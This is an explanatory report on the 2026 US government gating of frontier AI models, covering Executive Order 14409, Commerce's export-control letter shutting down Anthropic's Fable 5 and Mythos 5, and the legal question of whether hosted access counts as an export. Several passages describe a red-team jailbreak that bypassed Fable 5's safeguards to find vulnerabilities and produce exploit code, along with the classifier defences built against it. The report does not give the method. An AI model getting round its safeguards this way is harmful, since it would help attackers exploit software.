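# Executive licensing of access to dual-use AI models: how it works, whether it changes developers, and how long it lasts

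## What a government gate on AI models is

Executive licensing of AI models means that a government's executive branch decides who may use a model, and from what date, without a statute written for the purpose. The United States began doing this in 2026. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models for every customer. By the end of the month OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

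A gate is any government step that decides whether, when or to whom a developer may give access to a model. A licence is stricter, because a company must obtain permission before it acts or face a penalty. A de facto licence is a permission that no law formally requires but that a developer cannot in practice do without. The Trump administration calls its review voluntary, but the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that it is voluntary in name only.

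### The technology behind the gate

Export lawyers use the term dual-use for goods that serve both civilian and military ends. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, gives the examples of sensors, lasers and avionics, which fall under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some forty states on what to control. AI models are now considered dual-use mainly because they can be used for hacking. A model that can find an unnoticed flaw in a large program helps attackers exploit it about as much as it helps the program's owner repair it. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it offered the model first to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

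Mythos is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its day. Because the standard rises as models improve, a frontier model this year will be an ordinary one next year. The Center for American Progress considers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the clear leaders among American developers. It says Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft are also building frontier models, as are DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

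How well anyone can control a model depends largely on how its developer supplies it. A model's weights are the numerical values it acquires in training, and together with its architecture they make up the whole working model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, and no later order will bring the copy back. Most customers instead have hosted access, which means they send requests over the internet to the provider's servers and receive answers without ever getting the weights. A provider can shut off hosted access within hours. Anthropic received the Commerce letter at 5:21 pm and announced the shutdown the same day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

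Providers also add safeguards to hosted models, such as training them to refuse certain requests, blocking others with filters, and monitoring for users who persist. Users sometimes get around these safeguards with techniques called jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak works in particular circumstances, while a universal one opens up a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic wrote that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for its Fable 5 model, and that it doubted any provider could make a model perfectly resistant. It was defending its own product at the time, though the second remark admits a limitation.

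A government reviewer can ask what a model can do with its safeguards off or how hard those safeguards are to get past, and the two questions may lead to different conclusions. Fable 5 is the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center for Justice, 2026). The executive order's test concerns a model's abilities in computer security. Anthropic understood the Commerce letter, now known as the June 12 directive, to be a response to a reported jailbreak, but the letter gave no details of the security concern.

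### Statutes, regulations, orders and letters

Congress passes statutes, and only Congress can repeal them. A regulation is a rule that an agency writes under power granted by a statute, and the agency normally publishes it. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the agencies. It can tell an agency to build a test for AI models, but it cannot require a private company to submit to the test unless a statute provides that power. Orders are also easy to undo. Trump rescinded Biden's October 2023 order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

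Export controls on dual-use items have their own statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Under ECRA, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls and issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations allow BIS to tell a single company, in a confidential letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. This letter, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, imposes the requirement at once, without public rulemaking, and the company's competitors may never learn of it.

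The June 12 directive took this form, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Commerce cited a part of the EAR about military-intelligence users in certain countries and a provision of ECRA on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security. A US official confirmed to reporters that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the public could not read it until Bloomberg published it on June 16.

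Under the EAR, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export, and it is how a letter about exports could cover Anthropic's own foreign employees. It is much less certain that the letter could also cover a customer who only types questions into a hosted model.

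With each step down from statute to letter, the government can act faster, its reasons are harder to see, and it has more discretion, which is the power to decide case by case without binding published criteria.

### A ladder of gates

Gates differ in how much they let the developer decide. A notification gate leaves nearly every decision to the developer, who must give the government certain information and may then proceed. The Biden-era order worked this way for frontier laboratories, requiring them to share the results of their safety tests (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*).

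In voluntary testing, officials get access to the model itself, but only if the developer agrees. Developers have agreements of this kind with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

In a timed review, the developer hands over the model, waits for a set period, and then goes ahead unless an official has some other power to stop it. The executive order provides for a voluntary review of this kind, with a window of up to 30 days.

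A licence requirement changes the default from allowed to prohibited, so a developer that gets no answer from the government cannot provide access. After 12 June, Anthropic needed permission from BIS before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

Prohibition, the strictest level of control, forbids an act no matter who asks to do it. The US Treasury's sanctions on Russia, which cover some cloud-based services, come close to this, although the Treasury can grant exceptions.

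In 2026 the US government used the three middle rungs: voluntary testing, timed review and a licence. The licence requirement amounted to a prohibition while it lasted, because Anthropic cut off all users, including Americans, to be sure of complying. OpenAI's case is harder to classify. When the company previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it limited access to a small group of partners, told the government who they were, and said it was doing so at the government's request. No published rule required this, but OpenAI had seen a competitor lose its best products two weeks earlier, which gave it more reason than usual to agree.

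### What the executive order provides

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is the official text of Executive Order 14409. Much of it concerns the government's own computers. Agencies had 30 days, until 2 July, to prioritise the defence of federal systems and to form a clearinghouse, under the Treasury, where companies and operators of critical infrastructure would coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Section 3 deals with new models and set a 60-day deadline, 1 August, for the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), working with other offices.

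Their first task was to develop a classified benchmark for measuring how capable a model is in computer security. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, the military's electronic intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The order doesn't define the term further. The law firm Latham & Watkins warned its clients in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) that the threshold might never become public, so developers who want to know whether a model is covered will have to ask.

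California, New York and Illinois instead define a frontier model by its training computation, with a threshold of more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. Computation is a crude measure of danger, because a model trained with less computation could be very good at hacking and still fall below both thresholds. A test of ability would catch that model, but if the test is secret, developers can't work out their result in advance, as they can with computation.

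The second task was to design what the order calls a voluntary framework, with three parts. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model. It may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property and guard against insider threats. It may also work with the government to choose those partners, which get to use the model before the public does. The stated aim of early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The order sets no criteria for who qualifies as a trusted partner.

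The 30-day window closes when the trusted partners get the model, as Latham & Watkins point out, and not at the later public launch, as press accounts often suggest. The government's first look should therefore take at most 30 days, but the public may wait much longer, because the order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves. The order also contains no pass mark and no procedure for a model that alarms the people testing it.

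The administration's claim that the review is voluntary rests on section 3(c), under which nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal authority, including BIS's authority over exports. On the wording alone, the Center for American Progress therefore goes too far in seeing a stark contradiction between the clause and the June 12 directive. A company could decline the review without breaking any rule and still receive a letter from Commerce. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said the administration would likely use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Section 5 also rules out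 any right to sue based on the order.

The Congressional Research Service saw the opposite weaknesses: major developers might not participate, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find much. The order also provided no new funding.

An earlier draft, which Trump was due to sign on 21 May, gave the government more time with a model, up to 90 days. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, compared the two versions and found that the draft otherwise closely resembled the final order, including its disclaimer. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already in the air. Trump said that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and feared for the American lead over China, CyberScoop reported that day in *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. Frazier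 and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, trace the reversal to a call that morning from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, who reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review could become a de facto licensing regime. Frazier and Rozenshtein favoured the draft but granted that 90 days was a real burden for a company in a race. They also doubted that the government had enough staff for the reviews, since developers had recently launched six models within three months.

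### Testing agreements before the order

By then, government testers had been seeing unreleased models for almost two years. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public launch and give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding.

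The institute has since become CAISI. On 5 May 2026 it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards weakened or removed, which lets testers measure the models' abilities directly. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

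Frazier and Rozenshtein regarded the draft order as largely an extension of this arrangement with some coordination added. But CAISI is a standards body that tests by agreement, while under the order the NSA decides which models are covered and the government helps choose who else may use them early. Cooperation in testing had also given little protection. Anthropic says that it worked with the US government and others to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the directive still came.

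### The events of 2026

- April: Anthropic announces Mythos and offers it to selected partners ahead of any wider launch.
- 5 May: CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 21 May: Trump postpones the executive order in its 90-day version.
- 2 June: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with a window of up to 30 days.
- 12 June: Commerce requires a licence for foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shuts both down.
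- 23 June: A company named Legion Legaltech challenges the directive in federal court in Washington.
- 26 June: OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners only, at the government's request.
- 30 June: Commerce ends the directive, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert.
- 1 July: Anthropic restores access, a date given in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.
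- 8 July: Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.
- Early August: The administration completes the framework but does not publish it.
- 10 September: The framework is still secret, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports.
- 29 September: Six companies sign a voluntary accord on internal controls and audits, the subject of Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
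- 13 October: Which models the framework covers is still an open question for Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*.
- 3 December: The signatories agree to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

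## The June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models

The June 12 directive is the only case in which the US government has formally required a licence for access to an AI model already on the market. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The dates and most of the wording of the government's letters are public. Accounts of the earlier phone calls come mostly from officials and people close to Anthropic who spoke to reporters anonymously.

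### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders. Subscribers to most paid plans could use Fable 5 at no extra cost for the first two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*.

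Anthropic's relations with Washington were already poor. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in March, and the two sides had since also quarrelled over the Glasswing partners. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that were to receive the earlier Mythos model. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

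The immediate cause of the directive was a discovery by researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

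Reports differ on how that conversation came about. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy mentioned the flaw during a call with White House officials about something else, and that the officials referred him to Bessent. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's side who said the company was answering a request for feedback. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a Financial Times report that Jassy spoke on Friday and raised concerns about frontier models in general. Amazon has declined to discuss the details. At least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

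On Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and others met to decide on a response. Officials then spoke three times with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. An Anthropic source said the company was told at 1 pm that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". It did not take them down. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm. Quartz (2026) reports that Trump personally authorised the restriction.

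On the Anthropic source's timeline, the 90-minute deadline was given by phone and expired at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the letter existed. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, instead describes the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the letter, but the letter allowed no time for compliance.

### Why the models went dark for everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the two models to any destination or any foreign person anywhere. The requirement explicitly covered deemed exports. It was to last "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available.

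The directive did not bar American users, but Anthropic said it could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it could not separate them from everyone else. Knowing a user's location would not have helped much, because the rule treated a French engineer in Chicago as a foreign person, just like one in Paris. Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software, and Greenberg Traurig warned clients that the controls could extend to internal tools and automated agents that send work to the model for a foreign employee. The rule might also have shut out some of the Anthropic researchers needed for the repair.

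It is unclear whether the government wanted a total shutdown. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, wrote that Anthropic "chose" to remove the models completely. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, added that doing so may have served a political purpose for the company. But thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report of a call that evening in which Amodei told Lutnick the rule meant that Anthropic could not have the model out, and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." If the people who described the call remembered it correctly, Commerce used the wording about foreigners to take the model off the domestic market too, which it had no obvious power to order directly.

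The administration also refused to make exceptions for allies. British Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked it to exempt British nationals and companies, and an administration official called the idea "completely illogical", according to press reports that thezvi collected. The refusal is easier to explain if the administration was worried about a defect in the product than if it was worried only about Chinese or Russian spies.

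### The administration's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, made the administration's case publicly on 13 June. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable, and that Amodei refused when officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (summarised in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging". Another person familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and said the controls would never have come if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

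In its 12 June statement, Anthropic described the flaw as narrow. It wrote that the technique had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. The government had given it only verbal evidence. A person close to the company denied that officials had begged, or even asked, Anthropic to work with them. The person said Anthropic got only the 90-minute deadline, with no details of the threat.

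Anthropic later added to the evidence on how much the bypass achieved by giving the same tasks to other models. It found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic ran these tests on its own behalf, but it also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Their support is weaker evidence about the flaw, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. If she was right, the other signatories were relying on what they had heard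 about it.

On 12 June Anthropic wrote only of finding vulnerabilities, but on 30 June it acknowledged that Fable 5 had also produced exploit code in one case. For a model with these safeguards, producing exploit code is more serious than finding vulnerabilities, even if other models can do it too.

The administration's technical case is much harder to judge. A White House official said that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof", but didn't describe what the agency found. Six days after the directive, four House members, two from each party, were still asking Lutnick for the evaluations behind it and the names of the people who prepared them. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether the ability that worried officials was unique to Anthropic's models.

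Anthropic and the administration were partly addressing different questions. Anthropic compared what the bypass produced with what anyone could get elsewhere. The administration seems to have cared more about what the model could do without its safeguards. One official told Axios that other models were not a threat because they did not exceed the bar Mythos had set. On that reasoning, any hole in Fable 5's safeguards matters, because a better attempt might bring out abilities that weaker models lack. thezvi, who thinks Anthropic is right on the facts, suggested testing whether the technique brings out such abilities by trying it on real software with unpatched flaws that Mythos had managed to exploit and weaker models had not. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparison it published covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

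The two accounts agree that officials told Anthropic on Friday to take the model down, and that Anthropic had not done so when the letter came. They differ on whether the company could have kept the model up while it repaired the flaw, and on how long officials had tried to persuade it. An official told Axios that the talks went on for hours early on Friday. A person close to Anthropic told Politico that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes. Politico's White House source said that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model. thezvi thought the government's demand was nonsense but believed Anthropic should have complied while it argued.

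The complaint about evidence is well founded, but it applies only to the lack of a written explanation from the government. Anthropic had heard about the flaw from Amazon, and by Friday evening it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the decision. In his letter, later made public, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them by diversion. He did not explain what made the risk unacceptable that week.

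Anthropic's supporters also say that the government had a chance to object before the launch, but sources on the company's side differ somewhat on how officials responded. One told Axios that Anthropic had notified officials several times and that they did not object, while another told Reuters that the government had approved the launch. No law required approval, and officials' silence would not have counted as approval. No documents support either account, although the administration does not seem to have disputed that it knew the launch was coming.

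The jailbreak does not explain why the directive also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to begin with and went only to chosen partners, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards made little difference to it. The White House may have acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had had access to Mythos, as Albergotti reported from a single unnamed source, and this would fit the letter's language about diversion. But an Anthropic spokesperson said that officials never raised the subject in the talks about the jailbreak, and thezvi, citing The Verge, thinks the story was a garbled version of the earlier trouble over the telecommunications firm.

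Some observers suspected that the directive was punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks denied this, but Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made the denial less convincing by publicly celebrating the directive, as Rozenshtein notes. Days before the directive, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable. The company's objection was to how the government had used such a power and to the facts it had relied on.

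### Two weeks of talks and a partial exemption

Talks began the next day. Lutnick and Cairncross represented the government, and co-founder Tom Brown and policy chief Sarah Heck represented Anthropic. The company also flew senior security researchers to Washington, where they met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. Herrera and Nolan report that the two sides had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that no one could bypass, which many specialists consider impossible for any current model.

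Lutnick made the first concession on Friday 26 June. In a letter to Brown, he exempted Mythos 5 from the licence requirement for the organisations on an attached list and for their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use the model again. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick credited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and launches.

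Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction, so for a few days the version with fewer safeguards was coming back while the safer one remained off the market. The government could vet a hundred institutions by name but not the whole public, so it solved the easier problem first. Lutnick also kept the power to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

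### What Anthropic changed and promised

During the talks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the older Opus 4.8 model handles the request instead.

Anthropic already set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, as a margin of safety, and it maintained that Amazon's technique had got past them only for requests within that margin. The new classifier widened the margin, so ordinary coding and debugging would trigger it more often. The settlement therefore made the product somewhat less useful for users. Anthropic promised to reduce these false alarms over time.

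CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, testers in the department that ordered the shutdown thought well of Anthropic's original safeguards.

The company also made four broader promises to the government:

- early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and staff to help officials test them
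- quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and misuse
- dedicated research teams and computing power for joint work on AI security
- work towards a shared, voluntary standard for all frontier developers

Some of this continued the testing that Anthropic already did with the government, and the company did not say exactly which parts were new.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores each jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale might have shortened the June argument. It would also have favoured Anthropic, because a bypass that yields only what other models already provide gets a low score on the first measure.

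### The withdrawal and its conditions

Commerce withdrew the controls on Tuesday 30 June. Lutnick announced on X that the two models no longer needed a licence, and said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Fox Business, in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, noted that it was not clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The new classifier is the obvious candidate, though it falls well short of the perfect safeguards they had reportedly demanded. The department first narrowed the licence requirement and then dropped it, without ever announcing that it had granted a licence.

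Lutnick's letter that day tied the withdrawal to three commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic would look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. The mention of future models matters most because it extended the agreement beyond the two products that had caused the dispute. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments are not public, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether Anthropic had broken one.

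The licence requirement lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on Wednesday 1 July, so the public waited 19 days to get the model back. Some sources use the first figure and others the second. Lutnick and other officials spoke of two weeks, about how long it took to reach the partial exemption.

Fable 5's users regained the access they had before the directive, apart from the extra blocking. Mythos 5 came back only for a set of US organisations. Commerce no longer required a licence for Anthropic's other Glasswing partners, in the US or abroad, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on their access. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a return to the status quo before the directive, which was broadly true for Fable 5 but not for Mythos 5.

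## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

Anthropic's customers had only hosted access to the two models, and Commerce treated that as exporting. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this as stretching laws on the transfer of technology to cover "mere usage". Lutnick ended the licence requirement on 30 June without giving up this legal claim. He wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for exports of the models, including deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

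Commerce's position would let it restrict almost any American AI service by letter. If that position is wrong, the June 12 directive lawfully covered few people beyond those who handle the models' weights.

### Export, deemed export and release

ECRA and the EAR apply to "items", meaning commodities, software and technology. "Technology" here means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, such as a manual or a set of plans. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021) gives the statutory definitions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* gives the regulatory ones.

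An export in the ordinary sense is an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, in any manner. Emailing a controlled design to Berlin is an export, and so is mailing it. The deemed-export rule, which concerns foreign persons inside the United States, applies only to the release of technology or source code (a program as programmers write it). The regulations expressly exclude object code, the version a computer runs, which people can hardly read.

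Technology or source code is released when a foreign person learns it by inspecting an item, or when people exchange it in speech or writing. Either way, the foreign person has to learn something controlled, so merely seeing a closed machine does not count.

A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups, such as refugees. *Export ban on Mythos and Fable 5*, from the Dutch legal advisers ICTRecht, omits these exceptions when it says that giving access to anyone without US citizenship counts as an export. A German engineer in California can see controlled technology without a licence if they have a green card, but may need one if they are on a work visa.

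### How a letter creates a duty

Most exports need no licence. Even an item subject to the EAR can go to most countries without one unless another rule requires it. An "is informed" letter imposes that requirement on one company, and ECRA provides for such letters by letting BIS inform people "individually by specific notice". Anthropic could therefore lawfully make an export on the morning of 12 June but be punished for making the same export that evening.

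According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, a licence was needed to send the models out of the United States, move them between or within foreign countries, or release them to a foreign person on American soil. Anthropic could apply through the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) online portal, but its chances were poor because the letter relied on section 744.22 of the EAR. BIS reviews applications under that section with a presumption of denial, according to its *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*.

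BIS had sent letters of this kind before, including some to Nvidia about sales to China, the law firm HSF Kramer notes. They usually concern particular counterparties and often come before a broader public rule. Just Security therefore considered the letter new only in its breadth. The procedure is also quicker than ordinary licensing, in which the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had neither gone through interagency review nor needed it, S&P Global (2026) reported.

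Such a letter can require a licence for an export, but it cannot turn something else into an export, because the powers behind it cover only exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country.

### The government's argument

Commerce did not explain in the letter why using a model should count as exporting it. Lawyers have had to piece the argument together from the wording and the citations, and it seems to run as follows:

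1. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are items subject to the EAR.
2. ECRA's provision on emerging technology and section 744.22 of the EAR allow Commerce to require a licence for exporting them, by letter.
3. Giving a foreign person access to a model sends it abroad or releases it to that person.
4. Anthropic therefore needs a licence before any foreign person uses either model.

The conclusion does follow if the first three claims are true.

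### Whether a model is a controlled item

Commerce's legal authority is fairly strong, at least over the weights. The EAR cover nearly everything located in the United States and everything of US origin wherever it is, and section 744.22 applies to any such item, whether or not it is on the control list. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the actual technology.

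But Lutnick's letter named the models, not their weights. Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Technology has to be necessary for some other item, and Lutnick did not identify one. Commerce could avoid this problem by calling the models software, which is an item in its own right. But it would then face the exclusion of object code, because a model in service is much more like a program that a machine runs than one that a person reads.

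Anthropic might also have argued that Fable 5 was already public. The EAR do not apply to software or technology that its owner has published, meaning made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Harvard Law Review considers this argument plausible. The argument looks weak for a hosted model, because subscribers could use Fable 5 but never received a copy they could pass on, and Mythos 5 went only to selected partners.

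The exclusion is still awkward for Commerce. Anthropic exported nothing unless using Fable 5 amounts to receiving it, and in that case Anthropic had been offering the model to any member of the public who subscribed, which seems much like publishing it.

### The two legal grounds for the letter

Section 744.22 lets BIS require a licence when an export carries an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela. A "military-intelligence end user" is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU.

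The regulation defines a military-intelligence *use* quite narrowly, as one that involves building, operating or maintaining things such as items on the US Munitions List. A hacker who asks Fable 5 about a flaw in a bank's software is hardly doing that. But the narrow definition does not invalidate the letter, because BIS may also act on a risk that a listed country's military intelligence service will be the *user*, whatever it does with the item.

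The worldwide scope is harder to defend. Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person, including ordinary citizens of allied countries such as Norway. Commerce's best answer is the risk of diversion, since a customer in Oslo might be a front for the GRU, and a provider that cannot check nationality cannot spot fronts either. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis. Still, the regulation refers to "specific exports", and a requirement that covers all exports to everyone abroad is not specific. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

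The other ground, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, is not tied to particular countries. It directs the Commerce Secretary to control the export of emerging and foundational technologies, and lists informing a person that a licence is required as an example of an interim control. So Congress clearly approved of letters here, but they can cover only "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", according to FindLaw's text of the statute.

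Subsection (a) sets up an interagency process for identifying technologies essential to national security. The agencies must consider how far a technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would keep it from spreading. The process must also include public notice and comment. Read naturally, the statute requires the government to identify a technology before controlling it.

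Nobody in the government has publicly pointed to such an identification for frontier models. Kessler's testimony doesn't settle the matter, because he was comparing the letter with ordinary licence applications and did not discuss section 4817. The statute describes the process as ongoing and provides interim controls for urgent cases, which a defender of the letter could cite. Those controls let Commerce act before it has written a full regulation, but nothing in the text similarly lets it skip identification.

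If section 4817 does not authorize the letter for this reason, section 744.22 still could, because it separately allows Commerce to inform a company that it needs a license. Commerce would then have to justify a worldwide license requirement under a rule about military intelligence in ten countries.

### Whether access is a release

Commerce evidently meant to restrict use of the hosted models, although HEAL Security's list of restricted acts includes sending, moving and releasing them, but not using them. Someone reading the letter without background might have thought that Anthropic could keep serving customers as long as the weights stayed where they were. But the exemption of 26 June covered the approved organisations' foreign employees, who would not have needed one if using a hosted model were not an export. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Lutnick told Amodei the point was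 to take the model out of use.

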